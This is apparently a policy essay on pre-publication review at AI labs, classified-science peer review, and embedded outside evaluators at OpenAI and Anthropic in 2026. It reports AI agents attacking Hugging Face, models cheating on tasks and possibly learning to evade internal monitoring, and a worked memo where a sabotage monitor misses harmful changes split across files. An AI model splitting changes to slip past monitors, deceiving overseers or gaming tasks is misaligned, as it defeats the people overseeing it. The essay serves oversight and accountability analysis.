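A lab can do better than the agencies because it has far fewer authors and can start with narrow rules. It should review only documents that contain something its guide restricts or doesn't cover. If it reviewed every harmless email, it would soon have a backlog like the CIA's. Legally protected reports must stay outside the procedure, since an employee shouldn't need the company's permission to contact a regulator.

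One named reviewer, with a named deputy, should decide whether to clear a document. Neither should work in the author's chain of command or in communications. Under the CIA's rules for current staff, the author's managers reviewed a document first, but in a lab they may be the people it criticises. Having a single reviewer also makes it clear who can give permission. If the researchers' account is right, Balesni lost his job even though he had kept his managers informed.

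The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, proposes giving agencies three days to review texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for texts up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. A lab could allow one working day for a page, five for a typical memo and ten for a long paper. The reviewer should give a written reason and an end date for each cut. Authors should have two working days to appeal, and someone other than the reviewer should answer within two more.

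The lab also needs a list of approved readers who have signed a confidentiality agreement and don't work for a competitor. Safety staff should be able to nominate people, and the lab shouldn't reject anyone for having criticised it, or the list will soon contain only people who are sympathetic to the lab.

It is harder to decide what should happen if the reviewer misses the deadline. Some reformers want a late agency to lose the power to object, because otherwise it can suppress a text by doing nothing. The Knight Institute would stop a late agency from punishing the author for publishing without clearance. But disclosure is irreversible, and a reviewer who is ill or overworked could accidentally release a training method. A dishonest employee could also bury a secret in a long document and submit it just before a holiday.

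If the deadline for clearing a document passes without a decision, the next step should depend on who will read it. The author should be free to send it to approved readers after removing any line that the lab's guide says must stay inside. These readers have signed an agreement, so a mistake would do limited damage. A document meant for publication should instead go to the person who hears appeals, who then has two days to decide. The lab should also log every request and publish the average waiting time, and its executives should have to use the same queue.

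Conversations don't fit this procedure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once required staff to submit an outline of topics before an unstructured discussion with outsiders. Requiring an outline for every phone call would end most useful conversations. A lab could instead approve a list of topics once, at the start of a project with an evaluator, and let staff discuss those topics freely.

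### One memo, day by day

The memo about the coding model could illustrate the procedure. Its author has already labelled its ten lines and wants comments from an evaluator who is on the approved list and a professor who isn't.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The author submits the memo. The reviewer confirms receipt, which starts the five-day clock, and sends the professor a confidentiality agreement. |
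| 2 | The reviewer shows line 6, on how the model reuses its layers, to a training engineer. The engineer confirms that a rival could copy it. |
| 3 | The head of safety asks the reviewer to cut line 9, which records that two engineers wanted a delay. The reviewer asks what harm the line would do. The only answer is that it would look bad, so the line stays, without names. |
| 4 | The reviewer cuts lines 6, 8 and 10, as the author expected, and also line 7, on the model's test scores, because the model is unannounced. Each cut comes with a written reason and an end date. The evaluator receives the rest. |
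| 5 | The author appeals against the cut to line 7, pointing out that the evaluator has signed an agreement and already knows about the model. |
| 7 | The person hearing the appeal restores line 7, and the author sends it to the evaluator. |
| 8 | The professor signs the agreement, joins the approved list and receives the same version. |
| 10 | The evaluator replies with a question about line 3. |

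If the reviewer and the deputy had both been away all week, the evaluator would still have received the memo after day 5, without lines 6, 8 and 10. The professor would have had to wait for the agreement. A public version would need a separate decision.

According to line 3, all 29 sabotage attempts that the monitor missed split the harmful change across several files. The evaluator asks how many of the 400 staged attempts did this. The author checks and finds 40, so the monitor caught only 11 of those 40, just over a quarter. The claim in line 1 that the monitor will catch most attempts is true of the test as a whole, but false for a model that has learned to split its changes. The author corrects line 1 before anyone relies on it.

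## How classified science gets independent criticism

A question from an outside evaluator led to a correction in the memo about the coding model, but only because the lab had let the evaluator read the memo. Governments have also needed independent criticism of work they can show to almost no one, such as warhead designs and secret ciphers. They have tried rival laboratories, panels of academics with security clearances, secret journals and one-off reviews, with mixed results.

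### Two laboratories that check each other

Oppenheimer led the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico during the Second World War. In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. Both laboratories design the nuclear part of warheads, and a third, Sandia, engineers most of the rest. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new warheads, and underground nuclear tests showed whether the designs worked.

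The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a nuclear test as in some sense the ultimate peer review. Since the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories have had to rely much more on expert reviewers, their own and each other's.

Rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos helped expose a serious error in the 1980s. Livermore was developing a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to destroy Soviet missiles from space, and the physicist Edward Teller was telling officials in Washington that it was progressing quickly. Livermore measured the beam's brightness with mirrors during underground tests. Some of its physicists suspected that the mirrors also gave off light when the bomb heated them. Los Alamos checked this in a 1984 test of its own and found that they did, so the earlier measurements were unreliable.

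Livermore's managers handled the criticism badly. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design there, wrote letters correcting Teller's claims, but the laboratory's director wouldn't let him send them. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. A rival laboratory able to check the physics still had no way to make sure that the president's advisers heard the result.

For warheads in the stockpile, a 2002 law makes this kind of obstruction harder. Every year the directors of the three laboratories must assess whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Each director uses a "red team", which includes experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The secretaries of energy and defense can add comments, but they must send the directors' reports unchanged to the president, who passes them on to Congress.

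It is hard to say how well this works because the United States has not tested a nuclear warhead since 1992. Earlier experience suggests some caution. In 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reviewed warhead safety for the House Armed Services Committee and reported that new three-dimensional calculations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation in some warheads than the laboratories had believed. Two laboratories that use similar methods can make the same mistake and so miss it in each other's work.

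The National Academies' committee was broadly satisfied with peer review at the laboratories but worried about the people who would do it in future. It found too little design competition to maintain the necessary skills (Tabirian, 2016, *Committee*). Livermore had won a contest for a new warhead in 2007, but Congress cut off the money before anyone built it. This matters for review as well as production, because someone who has never designed a warhead will find it harder to spot flaws in another team's design. In late 2015 Congress set up a programme to give weapons designers more practice. Sandia has a further problem because no other laboratory does similar enough work to act as its rival.

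### JASON

JASON is a group of several dozen academics, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government since 1960. Members have security clearances and spend part of each summer on studies that government agencies pay for. They keep their university jobs and choose new members themselves.

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON soon found another sponsor in the Pentagon. The Pentagon dropped the group in 2019, and the agency that runs the weapons laboratories took over the contract. JASON has kept control of its membership, but only because other parts of the government were willing to fund it.

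Agencies propose most of JASON's studies, but JASON can decline a study or suggest its own. During the Vietnam War, four members chose to study whether the United States would gain from using tactical nuclear weapons there, and concluded that it would not. The government did not release their report until more than 30 years later.

JASON's work on plutonium shows how such a group can help. A modern warhead has a plutonium shell called a pit in its core, which planners had assumed might last only 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed studies of plutonium ageing by Los Alamos and Livermore, and agreed with the laboratories that most types of pit should last at least a century. This weakened the case for a large new factory. In 2019 JASON complained that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority since 2006, and urged the government to restart pit production as soon as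 it could.

The laboratories don't always accept JASON's conclusions. In 2009 JASON found that existing programmes could extend the life of today's warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The three laboratory directors told a congressman they thought the public summary understated the difficulties. Congress could read the classified report and the directors' objections, and decide whom to believe. But sponsors control what the public sees, and for many studies they release only a summary of a few pages or nothing.

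### Secret journals

Researchers on classified projects can't submit their work to ordinary journals, so some agencies have created their own. The NSA started an internal technical journal in 1956. In the 2010s intelligence officials launched the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* so that secret cybersecurity research could be peer reviewed. Authors, referees and readers all need clearances, so they can discuss the actual method instead of a censored version, but they mostly work for the same few employers.

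Cryptography offers a good test of how such a closed community performs, because academics later worked on the same problems in public. In the 1970s IBM and the NSA both knew about a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and IBM designed the US encryption standard to resist it. Academics didn't publish the method until about 1990, so a small group of experts working in secret was more than 15 years ahead of them on this subject.

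In the other case, three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, worked out between 1970 and 1974 how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Their colleagues found the idea interesting but did little with it. American academics discovered it independently a few years later, and it became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. GCHQ's reviewers were right to find no error in the idea, but they failed to see what it was good for, which a larger and more varied group of readers might have noticed.

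### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen. The government would hold a spare key to every chip, split between two agencies. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and kept secret. Many people suspected that the NSA had built in a weakness.

To answer critics of the Skipjack cipher, the US standards agency, NIST, invited 11 outside experts to study it. They would need security clearances and would have to report publicly without revealing how Skipjack worked. Six declined. The five who accepted included Dorothy Denning, an academic who publicly supported the government's plan, and Ernest Brickell from Sandia, which the government owns. According to *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* (Farber, 1993), they met officials for a few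 days in June and then prepared questions for a second meeting.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, gave their verdict on 28 July, about five weeks after the first meeting. Part of it was a simple calculation. A Skipjack key was 80 bits long, and a key for the existing standard was 56 bits, so trying every Skipjack key would take

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{56}} = 2^{24} \approx 17 \text{ million}$$

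times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as an attack on the old standard was in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut. For that judgement they relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation, which five people could not have repeated in a summer.

The 1993 report's conclusion has held up reasonably well. The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher in 1998, and within months Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. They didn't break the full cipher, but its safety margin was much thinner than the report suggested.

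The system around the Skipjack cipher did worse than the cipher itself. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype device that used Skipjack. Each message carried a block of data that the police would need to recover the key, and the receiving device was supposed to reject messages without a valid block. Without needing to know how the secret cipher worked, Blaze found that a user could get a device to accept a false block, and so use the encryption without giving the police a way to recover the key.

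Brickell and colleagues wrote that security depended on the whole system, and that their review extended to other components. But they published their verdict on the cipher first, and no final report on the rest seems to have followed. The public therefore got an answer about the cipher's strength, the question the government most needed to settle. An AI lab could make the same mistake by asking reviewers to test the system that monitors its agents, but not to check whether some agents can run without it.

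### Cryptographic discoveries by AI in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both. It took more care with its next results, which concerned lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Two new US standards for protecting data against quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve.

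On 30 November Anthropic released four papers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one gave a new quantum attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. Rumours had been spreading for two weeks, including a false claim that somebody had broken RSA, a much older system still in wide use.

Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. They belonged to a new group of 21 experts, who published their verdict on the day of the release in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack's running time is roughly

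$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block in the system, $k$ is the number of blocks, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. With $k$ fixed, and ignoring constants, this grows like $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the exponent only from 64 to 81, whereas the exponent of an attack that took $2^n$ steps would double. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

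The constants matter a lot in practice, and the standards reach higher security by adding blocks while keeping $n$ at 256. The group estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, so older attacks still need far less computation. It expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached the same basic conclusion for the security firm Trail of Bits a day after publication, without needing Anthropic's permission.

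The review group's independence is plausible but informal. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group and then clarified that it was not an Anthropic group. Its website gave no rules for choosing cases or publishing findings, and Anthropic chose which members saw the results early. Still, the group went beyond Anthropic's question by urging AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. Outsiders can treat a failed attack as evidence that a system is secure only if they know how much effort went into it.

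Outsiders know far less about a separate set of discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. The companies had reported their findings to the government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

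Withholding the details of an attack until people can protect themselves is ordinary practice in computer security. But a software company can often fix a bug in weeks, while replacing the internet's cryptography will take years, and the companies have given no date for publishing them. Meanwhile, the public has no independent assessment like the one for the lattice papers and has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are.

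The NSA also asked the companies to stop looking for more. The unnamed sources in the Reuters report carried by Geo News said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that all three had complied. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA is also considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant findings.

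Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few labs. Sam Altman, by contrast, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

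The fear of theft is a real argument for a pause, because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. But two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others can too. The NSA has the expertise to judge the findings, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might want some weaknesses to survive. Its public call to abandon the affected systems counts against that suspicion. It would be better to replace an open-ended pause with a review in which a few independent cryptographers examine the restricted findings under clearance and publish their overall judgement, as the Skipjack reviewers did, but with freedom to choose their own questions.

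### What an AI company can't easily copy

Los Alamos and Livermore compete for prestige and projects, but they work for the same government department and can show each other nearly everything. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. Some checking between commercial rivals is therefore possible, though neither company had to reveal how it trained its models. A lab would risk less by sharing training secrets with a nonprofit evaluator, but few of the evaluator's staff will have trained a frontier model, so the National Academies' worry about reviewers without design experience applies to them too.

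Warheads stay in service for decades, so the weapons laboratories can review the same design every year, but an AI lab may replace a model before a careful review of it is finished.

JASON's members get their salaries from universities, so they can turn down a study. An evaluator whose work depends on access to a lab's models has less freedom to insist on an awkward question. Money from a foundation or the government would help, but the lab could still refuse the evaluator access.

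Dissent inside a laboratory can also survive if someone outside asks for it. In 1987 several members of Congress asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, whether the country needed to keep testing its warheads to be sure they worked. Kidder's answer contradicted the laboratory's leaders. Livermore published his report along with a rebuttal by colleagues, and he kept his job. Woodruff, who had no such invitation, couldn't get his letters sent outside the laboratory. An AI company could let any member of its safety staff attach a signed objection to a safety report, and require managers to pass the objection unedited to the board and outside reviewers.

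A company's public summary of a safety review is hard for outsiders to check. When JASON writes a classified report, members of Congress can compare it with the public version, but no elected official has a standing right to read an AI lab's full safety review. Until a law gives somebody that right, a lab could voluntarily send the full review to a regulator and have the reviewers write the public summary instead of its own staff.

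## Giving outside evaluators access inside the lab

Until recently, most outside evaluators worked from what a lab chose to send them, usually a model to test and answers to some questions. In 2026, a few began working in the labs' offices and reading internal records. One of the first groups to do this went to OpenAI to find out what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

### Six days at OpenAI

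On 28 July 2026 METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate incidents of this kind. It covered the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. Within a month, the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had finished their six days at OpenAI and published their report.

The three worked from OpenAI's records, including the agents' written reasoning, so they could try to explain why the agents acted as they did. The report's title, as METR lists it, describes a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, a narrower subject than how OpenAI came to run the test or how its managers responded to the attack.

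The three reviewers also had only six days, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if they split the reading, each would have had to get through about eight items a minute for eight hours a day. They must have relied on searches, samples or AI tools, and they had no easy way to tell whether OpenAI's records were complete. According to the dismissed researchers, OpenAI was also still writing its rules for the investigation.

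Still, six days inside a company can reveal things that testing a model from outside can't. In June, the month before the attack, METR (2026) had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the usual way, through the API that customers use. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the length of the tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure and relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

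METR was reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught some misbehaviour and that the company had reported it. But it warned that models might be learning to evade the monitoring, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems. The attack on Hugging Face came a few weeks later. In a later three-week exercise, METR and Redwood tested the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

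### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic says it also committed that month to stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman responded by promising that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

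Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker commitment than promising to treat those partners like employees, and the difference became important in November.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That time needs a limit, because otherwise a company can delay publication of an awkward finding by leaving the problem unfixed.

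Evaluators and academics had meanwhile written down what they wanted. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. No lab owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the lab, and no payment depends on what they find.
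2. Each lab takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can speak to the lab's board without a filter. The lab may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
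4. The lab doesn't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or otherwise, and their funding survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access that the lab's own senior staff would have for a comparable risk assessment, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

Some of the signatories work for Transluce, METR or SecureBio, which stood to gain from the access they requested. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and the third gives labs considerable leeway. A lab can describe almost any training method as a critical intellectual property interest, so it could comply with the letter and still temporarily remove most of the evidence from a report.

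The Forum also has a more formal standard, AEF-1, which defines minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR used it for its risk report on four companies in early 2026, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The standard is useful even when a lab refuses some of the conditions, because readers can see which ones.

### What the labs agreed to

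Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

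Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice under the Forum's stricter test because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The lab had signed agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them. The terms are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the OpenAI and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

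| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people with access. The first assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. | Apollo sends six people. Goodfire sends researchers who study model internals. |
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
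| Systems opened | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Apollo: selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems. METR: saved versions of one model in training, with transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce: a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts. Goodfire: model internals. |
| Who sets the questions | METR studied the pace of AI research. Anthropic dropped one planned check midway. | OpenAI agreed a subject with each. METR sets its own priorities within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. |
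| Equipment and vetting | Company hardware and workspace | A secure on-site environment. OpenAI supplies devices to Transluce's staff and screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic may remove any non-public information. METR may say that it did, and whether findings depended on it. | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material. Apollo and Transluce may explain how this affected their conclusions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. |
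| Staff conversations | About 15 interviews in the first assessment | Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
| Money | No payment; free use of models | No payment to METR or Transluce. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing. |

Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI may withhold evidence because it is unfavourable. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable." This rule will be hard to enforce, since the most damaging evidence about a model is often confidential. If a training record shows that a model learned to deceive its monitors, OpenAI could truthfully say that the record reveals how it trains models. Apollo could then tell readers that a redaction had weakened the case for its conclusion,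 but it couldn't show them the record.

Transluce can take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can approach the committee directly. The committee, which is supposed to oversee OpenAI, will also receive Transluce's unredacted report, so it can check whether OpenAI's redactions were fair. These arrangements partly meet the Forum's third condition. By contrast, Anthropic could redact METR's report unilaterally.

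The rule on staff conversations, which OpenAI calls attestation, has a reasonable purpose. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in May. The engineer may have misremembered, and Apollo shouldn't publish a serious charge on one person's word. It can check the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. But if Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI declines, the public won't learn about the shutdown. Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. A lab that wanted to show good faith would let the evaluator search the relevant logs whenever it refused to confirm a statement.

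The ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and much of what worries safety researchers happens before release, when a lab's own staff use a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep an unannounced product secret, but that reason mostly ends at release. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic in September and published its observations on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. OpenAI could likewise let Transluce publish when a model is released, and set a fixed publication date for results about models it never releases.

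Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic is also an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI may well learn a lot from the arrangement, but it deserves less weight as outside review.

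None of the four evaluators gets the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR found that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. OpenAI does not mention Altman's pledge and presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible evaluators. So far, OpenAI has kept the accord, the weaker of its two promises. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. If OpenAI widens the access then, the November programme will look like a cautious start.

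### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what embedded evaluators can find out and how much of it they can tell the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four for the Hugging Face investigation.

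METR concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

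Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change soon.

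The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public Risk Report with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two," a criticism nobody could have made from the public report.

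In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic then redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. Some redactions were hard to mention without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

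Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. The material Anthropic took out includes details of possible bottlenecks, so readers who want to test his extrapolation have the benchmark curve and METR's judgement, but not the evidence that bears most directly on whether the curve will continue.

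Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting the evidence. If it has found a way to train models faster, publishing the details could speed up its rivals, and an assessment of dangerous acceleration shouldn't add to it. The evidence also wouldn't have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to fit it together. That uncertainty is a good reason to let a second evaluator read the same redacted material. If the two organisations published separate estimates, readers could see how much depends on METR's judgement, and the estimates would give rivals almost no new information.

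### Does a stronger contract produce a fuller report?

METR's October review of Anthropic had much worse terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal Risk Report of August 2026. They examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it.

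Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They were less impressed by its safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had included in the internal report but left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

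| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | The company's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, covering February and March | Information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redaction | Companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to questions | Approval of the whole text | METR changed no conclusions |
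| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | The model and some information from Anthropic | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |

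The companies did not use their strongest powers to remove METR's conclusions, and the heaviest redactions came under one of the better contracts. How much a lab wants to remove seems to depend mostly on what the evaluator has seen, and an evaluator with employee-like access sees much more that a rival would want. But five reports by one organisation are a small sample, and an evaluator who knows that a company can block a report may write more cautiously from the start, even if the company never blocks one.

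In June, METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would check for confidential information and leave its conclusions alone. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight. Anthropic's October terms are a real improvement because the company gave up the power to suppress a verdict, although it could still suppress evidence and the resulting report had more missing from it.

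### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that METR can be independent of companies whose staff it knows so well. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. One member of the team inside Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

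METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that the company has not captured it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not support the company's conclusion, and it published its original and updated reviews with an account of what had changed. It criticised Anthropic again in October. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that METR made, and friendship is more likely to soften a judgement than to reverse it. Such ties are also hard to avoid, because most people who know how to assess a frontier model have worked at a lab or have friends who do. Labs should therefore add evaluators from outside this circle instead of replacing METR. Academics in statistics or security could check much of the reasoning without having trained a large model.

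A lab can also end the access. METR takes no money for its evaluations, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing a lab's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt it. But it can't do this work without the lab's systems, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Even a friendly arrangement depends on a few people, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been its contact for METR. A company that has publicly promised access will do some harm to its reputation by withdrawing it. The harm would be greater if each agreement ran for a fixed period, allowed the lab to end it early only for a serious security breach, and let the evaluator publish the lab's reason.

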